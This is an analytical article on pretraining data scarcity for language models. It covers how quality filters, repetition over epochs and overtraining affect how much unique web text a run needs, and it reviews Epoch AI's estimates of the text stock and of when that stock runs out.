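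The full pool contains a great many duplicates, few of which appear in small random samples. The researchers don't expect this to change their general conclusion, but it could change the compute estimate. Their billion-parameter results and the 10³⁰ FLOP estimate together imply that the necessary compute grows with roughly the square of the pool's size. Counting only the roughly 130 trillion distinct tokens in Common Crawl would then lower the estimate to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. However, four epochs over the full pool would repeat the most common boilerplate hundreds of thousands of times, which the small samples could not test. A sensible developer would remove those copies even after it had stopped using quality filters.

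All the models were dense, while most large open models are now mixtures of experts, which the researchers warn may be less stable and need more careful data selection. The ratio of 600 tokens per parameter comes from a mixture-of-experts model and counts only its active parameters, so a dense model trained at that ratio is much more heavily overtrained than the mixture-of-experts model.

DCLM-Pool ends in 2022, so it contains little of the AI-generated text now found on about a quarter of web pages. Nobody has repeated the experiment on a recent crawl, and unfiltered AI text may be better or worse for training than the human-written junk it partly replaces.

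Shuffled or irrelevant text mostly adds noise, but a model will learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it reads this often enough. To check how common such false statements are, the researchers searched the crawl for pages related to questions in four MMLU subjects and had an AI model classify them. Most of the pages neither supported nor contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.8 pages per question supported it and 0.23 contradicted it. The ratio of supporting to contradicting pages was higher in the other three subjects.

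The researchers also worked out when a filter helps with factual questions. Suppose a fraction p of the relevant training text gives the correct answer, and the model gives that answer with probability p. If the filter keeps a fraction t of the correct text and w of the wrong text, the probability becomes

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × w)

Filtering raises the share of correct pages only if the filter keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong pages than of the correct ones. In the medical genetics example, about 92% of the pages that take a side are correct. A filter that keeps 10% of the correct pages and 5% of the wrong ones raises that to 96%. The possible gain is small because most pages were already correct, while a very strict filter might remove every relevant page. Common myths and subjects where spam outnumbers accurate pages could be exceptions. Four exam subjects with distinctive keywords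 are a narrow sample.

### Choosing a filter when text repeats

Most developers have more compute than a single pass requires but not an unlimited amount, and they repeat their best text a moderate number of times. Two studies from 2026 measured the tradeoff directly.

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained models on a mixture of scarce high-quality text and plentiful ordinary text. The number of times the scarce text repeats is

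r = h × training tokens / unique high-quality tokens

where h is its share of the mixture. For example, if 10% of a 30-billion-token run comes from 26 million high-quality tokens, the run repeats them about 115 times.

They varied the filter that defined the scarce part. The top 1% of documents supplied 26 million tokens, and broader selections supplied up to 982 million. The top 5% did best in short runs, but the top 10% overtook it after about 5 billion training tokens. By 30 billion, the top 10% had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%. They measured loss on the classifier's reference text, which should have favored strict filters, so the result is stronger evidence for the broader selection than the losses alone suggest.

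Mixing the best text with ordinary text is another way to avoid overfitting. In their other experiments, which mixed languages or subjects, the best number of repeats for the scarce text reached 15 to 20, because the model kept seeing new ordinary text alongside it. A developer can therefore keep a strict definition of the best text and still use weaker text for the rest of the run.

In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the best mixture of text across quality levels. They removed duplicates from 15 trillion tokens of English web text, which left 3.7 trillion, and sorted the documents into six quality bands. In one comparison, two mixtures produced equally good models early in training, but the one that repeated the top 5% about 16 times ended with a worse model than the one that repeated it about ten times.

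Their law estimates how much a model learns from each band as

f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR / log K))

where f is the band's quality, M its unique tokens, R the average number of times training repeats them, K the total training tokens, and λ a rate that depends on model size. Further repeats add less and less, so at some point fresh text from a lower band is worth more.

For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, trained on as many tokens as the sampled pool contained, the mixture calculated from the law drew 50% of its tokens from the top 5% of the pool, 49% from the next 15%, and 1% from the band below. The run would repeat the top band ten times and the second band about three times, and leave out nearly 80% of the pool. In a test, this mixture did better than the preset alternatives. The law also predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters trained on 425 billion tokens,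 with an average error of 0.15%.

Small experiments can easily give the wrong answer about how strict the filter should be. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that a small trial and the full run repeat the same dataset a different number of times, even with the same mixture. If a trial uses 1% as many training tokens as the full run, text that the full run repeats 20 times may appear in the trial only once or not at all, so a filter that is too strict will look best in the trial. Liu and colleagues and Mohri and colleagues avoided this problem by shrinking the data pool along with the training run.

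### How far the results agree

Much of the dispute comes from comparing different kinds of training runs. Qin and colleagues distinguish runs limited by compute, by data and by model size, and the best filter can differ between them.

| Kind of training | Main evidence | Best filter |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, with plenty of text | Mizrahi and colleagues; Nait Saada and colleagues | Strict for small models, perhaps looser for larger ones |
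| Several passes over limited text | Goyal and colleagues; Sedova and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Looser as the best text repeats more |
| Unlimited compute, fixed pool | Mohri and colleagues | None, for large enough models |

The results in the second and third rows are compatible, because a model trained with unlimited compute eventually learns all it can from a small selection. They also fit Fang and colleagues' finding that ten epochs of strictly filtered text can beat one epoch of looser text. Ten epochs may be too few for a model to learn all it can from the strictly filtered text, and a large model needs more than one epoch to get the full benefit of the looser text.

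The open dispute about the first row is whether larger models do better with looser filters even when no data is repeated. Mizrahi and colleagues have reasonably good evidence that they do, up to about 10²² FLOP. Mohri and colleagues' experiments suggest the same effect of model size, but they involve too much repetition to settle the question. Nobody has published a direct test, which would compare several pass rates in single-pass runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more.

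Today's largest runs are much closer to the first two rows than to the third. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a compute-optimal run uses 41 trillion tokens, only 17% of one pass over DCLM-Pool. Even at 600 tokens per parameter, a run with the same compute makes slightly less than one full pass. In Mohri and colleagues' extrapolation, unfiltered text needs at least four passes to outperform filtered text.

A developer planning such a run therefore has good reason to keep filtering, but probably less strictly than DCLM-Baseline does. If the slower of Mizrahi and colleagues' two formulas held at this scale, the best selection would contain about 8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool, twice as many as DCLM-Baseline. Many of those tokens would be duplicates, and the run would still need about five passes through the selection.

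## Putting the steps together: worked estimates

For a compute-optimal training run at Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 4.6% of DCLM-Pool has to be good enough to train on. The calculation has four steps:

1. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run processes √(20 × 5 × 10²⁶ / 6), or 41 trillion, training tokens.
2. Training for four epochs gives a repetition multiplier of 3.7.
3. Dividing 41 trillion by 3.7 gives 11 trillion unique tokens.
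4. Dividing 11 trillion by the pool's 240 trillion tokens gives 4.6%.

The table repeats these steps for larger runs and for the indexed web, which has an estimated 510 trillion tokens. The last row comes from a forecast for 2030 that Mohri and colleagues cite.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Example | Training tokens (trillions) | Unique tokens needed (trillions) | Share of DCLM-Pool | Share of the indexed web |
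|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 (estimate) | 41 | 11 | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ | GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 56 | 15 | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | Forecast for 2028 | 408 | 110 | 46% | 22% |
| 1 × 10²⁹ | Forecast for 2030 | 577 | 156 | 65% | 31% |

These figures assume every training token is human-written web text. Real training runs also use code, PDFs and synthetic text, so they need less web text.

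### Whether the filters leave enough

The DCLM-Baseline pipeline keeps 1.6% of the pool, or 3.8 trillion tokens, which is about a third of what the smallest run in the table needs. The looser RefinedWeb rules keep 13%, and deduplication reduces that to about 10%, or 24 trillion tokens. This is enough for the first two runs but not for the third, which needs 110 trillion. The pool has about 68 trillion tokens of English text in total, so a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need text in other languages even without any quality filter.

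Hidden duplicates in DCLM-Baseline make the shortage worse. Only about 1.0 trillion of its tokens are unique, and the repetition multiplier is at most 16.4, so the dataset is worth at most about 16 trillion fresh tokens. That is too few for a compute-optimal run at Grok 4's scale, however many times the data is repeated.

Nobody has published a count of unique tokens for the text that the RefinedWeb rules keep. If duplicates are as common in it as in DCLM-Baseline, its 24 trillion tokens include about 6.3 trillion unique ones. A run at Grok 4's scale would then need a multiplier of 6.5, which takes about eight epochs over the unique text, or two passes over the dataset with its duplicates. A run at GPT-6 Astra's scale would need a multiplier of 8.9, which takes about 12 epochs, or three passes, and 35% more compute than training on fresh text. That may be possible, but only under the more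 favorable estimates of what repetition is worth. In the refit with standard weight decay, the multiplier levels off at 8.8, slightly less than the larger run needs.

Developers can make up part of the shortage by adding other sources. Reflection's mixture for Beam, which includes code, PDFs and several languages, has 13.7 trillion unique tokens, close to the 15 trillion listed for GPT-6 Astra in the table.

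### Overtraining and restricted text

Training on five times as many tokens per parameter, at the same compute, multiplies every share by √5, or about 2.2. Access restrictions also raise the shares, because they shrink the stock. Nicola Jones reports in a 2024 *Nature* feature that website owners restricted crawlers' access to 20–33% of the tokens in the best and most-used web sources that year, up from less than 3% in 2023. The next table shows the required share of DCLM-Pool if a third of the pool is unavailable.

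| Training compute (FLOP) | Basic case | Fivefold overtraining | A third of the pool off limits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 4.6% | 10% | 6.9% | 15% |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 6.3% | 14% | 9.5% | 21% |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 46% | 103% | 69% | 154% |
| 1 × 10²⁹ | 65% | 145% | 98% | 218% |

With fivefold overtraining, a run at Grok 4's scale needs 24.7 trillion unique tokens, slightly more than remain after filtering with the RefinedWeb rules. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the same overtraining needs more tokens than the whole unfiltered pool contains.

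The third column probably overstates how much text is unavailable, since full blocks covered only about 5% of the tokens in C4 as a whole. But the blocks are concentrated on the better sites, so they remove a larger share of the good text. If a third of the text that passes the RefinedWeb rules were unavailable, 16 trillion tokens would be left. That would barely be enough for a compute-optimal run at GPT-6 Astra's scale, even if none of those tokens were copies.

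### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the GPT-6 Astra run and the indexed web, which give a required share of 3.0%, and changes one input at a time. The range for the stock is the published 95% interval. The range for compute assumes that the compute estimate falls in Epoch AI's middle confidence grade. The ratio of tokens to parameters runs from the lowest value measured on filtered web text to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of tokens to active parameters.

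| Input | Range | Required share | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stock (trillion tokens) | 130–2,100 | 0.7–12% | 16 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9.4 × 10²⁵ to 9.4 × 10²⁷ | 0.9–9.4% | 10 |
| Tokens per parameter | 10–673 | 2.1–17% | 8 |
| Number of epochs | 1–10 | 1.4–11% | 8 |
| Share of training tokens that are human-written web text | 50–100% | 1.5–3.0% | 2 |
| Repetition multiplier at four epochs | 2.5–3.8 | 2.9–4.4% | 1.5 |
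| Share of compute spent on fine-tuning | 0–50% | 2.1–3.0% | 1.4 |

Compute has a wider range than the stock of text but affects the estimate less, because only its square root enters the calculation. If the errors in these two inputs are independent, the required share is between about 0.5% and 18%.

A developer knows its own compute, model size and number of epochs, so its main unknown is the stock of high-quality text. It can avoid estimating that stock by counting the tokens that pass its own filters and comparing the count with the number of unique tokens the run needs. Outsiders have to guess all four inputs.

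The choice of filter matters more than any single input in the table. The open English datasets made from Common Crawl contain between 0.2 trillion unique tokens (FineWeb-Edu) and 4.4 trillion (Nemotron-CC), a 22-fold difference. None reaches the 15 trillion that the GPT-6 Astra run needs with four epochs.

The ranking leaves out copyright law, which could matter more than everything else. The three largest openly licensed collections contain at most 4.2 trillion tokens, so the same run would need at least 3.6 times as many tokens as they contain.

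### How Epoch AI reaches 300 trillion tokens

The best-known estimate of the available training text is Villalobos and colleagues' figure of about 300 trillion tokens. They calculate this effective stock as

effective stock = raw stock × usable share × repetition gain

The indexed web contains a raw stock of 510 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that 10% to 40% of it is usable and that repeating data in training increases the effective stock by a factor of 3 to 5. Multiplying the raw stock by the lowest values gives 153 trillion effective tokens, and the highest values give 1,020 trillion. The geometric midpoints, 20% and about 3.9, give 395 trillion, close to the full paper's figure of around 400 trillion. The summary gives a rounded effective stock of 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

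That interval seems slightly too narrow. The 90% interval for the raw stock alone spans about a factor of ten, if its errors are roughly log-normal, and uncertainty in the other two inputs should widen the range. If all three are independent, the combined interval spans a factor of about 16, from roughly 100 to 1,600 trillion tokens.

Each effective token counts as one fresh token, so the largest compute-optimal run that the stock can support is

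C = 6D²/20

where D is the effective stock. For 400 trillion tokens this is 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the paper gives as about 5 × 10²⁸. For 300 trillion it is only 2.7 × 10²⁸.

With fivefold overtraining, the 20 in the formula becomes 100 and the limit for 400 trillion tokens is about 10²⁸ FLOP. The published limit is 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which corresponds to about 316 trillion tokens, so the two published limits seem to be based on slightly different stocks.

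### The duplicates in the estimate

The usable share is a share of deduplicated web text, but the calculation applies it to 510 trillion tokens that still contain duplicates. An index lists each web address only once, so repeat visits to a page don't add duplicates, but many pages carry the same text under different addresses.

When FineWeb deduplicated each crawl snapshot separately, it kept 56% of the tokens. That percentage is probably the best available guide to the size of the error, because a snapshot also contains few repeat visits. Applying it to the indexed web leaves 286 trillion tokens and lowers the midpoint estimate of the effective stock from 395 trillion to 221 trillion. The largest compute-optimal run falls to about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

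The true correction could be larger, because larger collections have a higher share of duplicates and the index holds about 100 times as many pages as a snapshot. But the low end of the usable range needs no correction for duplicates, because it comes from an experiment in which 10% was the share of a raw crawl.

A usable share of 20% is reasonable for a developer who can use every major language, even though Nemotron-CC's unique tokens are only 3.4% of the distinct text in Common Crawl. Nemotron-CC is in English and has no near-copies, while the 510 trillion tokens are in all languages. English accounts for 45% of Common Crawl's pages and 28% of the tokens in Mohri and colleagues' sample. Multiplying 20% by these English shares and then by 56% for deduplication gives 3.1% to 5.0%, so most of the gap comes from language and duplicates.

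A developer who wants only English has much less text to use. If the whole indexed web yielded usable English at the same 3.4% rate as Common Crawl, it would contain 17 trillion unique tokens of it. Training on these for four epochs would be equivalent to training on about 64 trillion fresh tokens, enough for a compute-optimal run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is already more than three quarters of that.

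### When the text would run out

Villalobos and colleagues expect a single training run to use the entire effective stock between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval), with a median of 2028. They based this estimate on two equally weighted projections of dataset size, one that extends the historical trend and one that starts from expected growth in compute.

The date depends surprisingly little on the stock. If training compute grows by a factor g each year and the stock changes by a factor k, the date moves by

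2 × ln k / ln g

years. With fivefold growth a year, correcting for duplicates (k = 0.56) brings the date forward by about nine months. A stock ten times as large delays it by 2.9 years, which agrees with Villalobos's remark to *Nature* that a tenfold increase "only buys you around three years." By the same formula, adding a quadrillion tokens of proprietary text to the indexed web would buy about 16 months. Villalobos puts that delay at a year and a half, assuming that one developer gets access to all of it.

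Overtraining can move the date much further. The summary's projection is full use by 2027 with fivefold overtraining and by 2025 with 100-fold overtraining. The 2025 date is consistent with the formula, since a run of 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 2,000 tokens per parameter would use 400 trillion tokens, and Grok 4's estimated compute is slightly higher. No public evidence shows that any leading developer trained this way.

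Outsiders can't rule out that a training run has already used as much text as the whole effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, but it seems unlikely, because the run would need an enormous collection of text and a fairly small model. At GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute, using that much text would take about 574 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a higher ratio for its active parameters, though sparse models also need more tokens per active parameter.

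Developers who run out of text could still make progress for a time by adding parameters while training on the same data, which is called undertraining. Villalobos and colleagues modeled this with the data fixed at 300 trillion tokens. The gains levelled off at what compute-optimal training would achieve with about 100 times more compute, but reaching that point took 100 to 1,000 times more actual compute. They estimate that progress could continue this way, at a slowing pace, for another three to six years.

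The equation from *Neural Scaling Universality* gives a similar limit. An infinitely large model would halve the sum of the size and data penalties. Achieving the same reduction through compute-optimal training takes 2⁶, or 64, times the compute.

### Why the 2022 forecast was too early

The first version of the estimate was much more pessimistic. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) gave two projections of when high-quality text would run out, with median dates of early and mid-2024. The later of the two 90% intervals ended in 2025.

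The team had based its estimate of high-quality text on three training datasets of the time: The Pile, MassiveText and the data for Google's PaLM model. About half of each was scraped web text, and most of the rest was books, scientific papers, news and code. It then estimated how much text existed in digitized books, papers and public code, and assumed that these would make up 30% to 50% of a larger dataset of the same kind. This gave 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. The later summary describes the result as about 10 trillion tokens.

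This method limited web text to 2.3 times the amount of text from the other sources, no matter how much good web text existed. Later research showed that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections. This finding raised the estimate about fivefold. Research on repetition then raised it by another factor of 2 to 5, according to the summary. Multiplying these factors gives only 100 to 250 trillion tokens, so they don't fully account for the new figure of 300 trillion.

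Datasets outgrew the 2022 stock on schedule. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro later used 33 trillion. Developers kept enlarging their datasets by using more of the web, repeating text and adding synthetic data.

The figure of 10 trillion tokens has held up better than the forecast date. Nemotron-CC has 4.4 trillion unique tokens of English web text, including a good deal that stricter filters would reject, and FinePDFs adds about 3 trillion tokens from PDFs. Roughly 10 trillion tokens is still a plausible estimate for text that passes a fairly strict filter. The forecast was wrong mainly because it treated that amount as the limit for a training run.

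The 2022 paper was also less pessimistic than its projected dates suggest. It called the assumption that trends would continue unrealistic and, based on a poll of some Epoch AI staff, put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at about 20%.

### Updates since 2024

Later work has mostly kept the 2024 estimate of the stock. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, puts human-written public text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, the same as the earlier 90% interval. Epoch AI expects that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030, especially with overtraining. It doesn't expect data as a whole to run out by then, because developers can add synthetic data or train on images, audio and video.

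The size of that second reserve is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* suggests that images, audio and video could triple the available data, and estimates 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens for 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. *AI in 2030* suggests that they could increase the data by a factor of ten or more, but notes that models are still weaker at understanding images than text. Nobody knows how much text an hour of video can replace.

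Estimates of how fast datasets are growing also differ. *AI in 2030* gives 2.7-fold growth a year for leading language models, while Epoch AI's page on dataset sizes gives 3.7-fold for language models in general. Growth was slower between the two open models mentioned above, at about 50% a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion in 2026. Starting from 33 trillion, open models would reach 300 trillion tokens in about 2032 at that pace, or in 2028 at 2.7-fold growth a year.

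Epoch AI does not seem to have re-estimated the stock in 2026. Its *AI scaling* page lists work from April to November on chips, spending, data centers and robots, but no new figure for text. The AI Index Report 2026 still gives the range of 2026 to 2032, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*. The most widely quoted dates therefore still come from a 2024 calculation that does not remove duplicates and predates most of the AI-generated text now on the web.

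A compute-optimal run at GPT-6 Astra's scale needs only about 3% of the indexed web. Elon Musk's claim that AI developers have exhausted all human data, reported in OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, is therefore wrong if taken literally, though it is closer to the truth for English text that passes commonly used filters. OpenMined also reports a statement by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the world has reached "peak data".

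### A checklist of errors

Anyone making or reading an estimate of this kind should check for six errors:

- Mixed denominators. FineWeb-Edu's pass rate of 8.7% seems to exceed the 6.3% that a run at GPT-6 Astra's scale needs. But the 8.7% is a share of FineWeb and the 6.3% is a share of DCLM-Pool. FineWeb-Edu contains 1.3 trillion tokens, and the run needs 15 trillion.

- Counting repetition twice. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP needs 110 trillion unique tokens, which looks like a comfortable 37% of Epoch AI's 300 trillion. The right comparison is with the run's 408 trillion training tokens, and the stock is too small.

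- Taking training tokens for unique tokens. Developers often announce totals that include repeats. A related mistake appears in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025), which defines overtraining as excessive reuse of data and says that it could bring exhaustion forward. Reusing data makes the stock last longer.

- Counting synthetic tokens as human text. In early 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. That is roughly four to six times as much as Common Crawl gains from newly found pages each year, but none of it adds to the stock of human writing.

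- Confusing words with tokens. A word is about 1.25 tokens, so the error is small, but it is easy to make. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) gives the unit for language models as tokens in one place and as words in another. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* describes the indexed web as about 500 trillion words of unique text. The underlying estimate appears to be the 510 trillion tokens, which are about 410 trillion words and include duplicates.

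- Reading one filter's pass rate as the amount of good text in the world. DCLM-Baseline's 1.6% depends on its developers' choice of cutoff and text extractor, and combining three extractors would raise it to about 2.7%.
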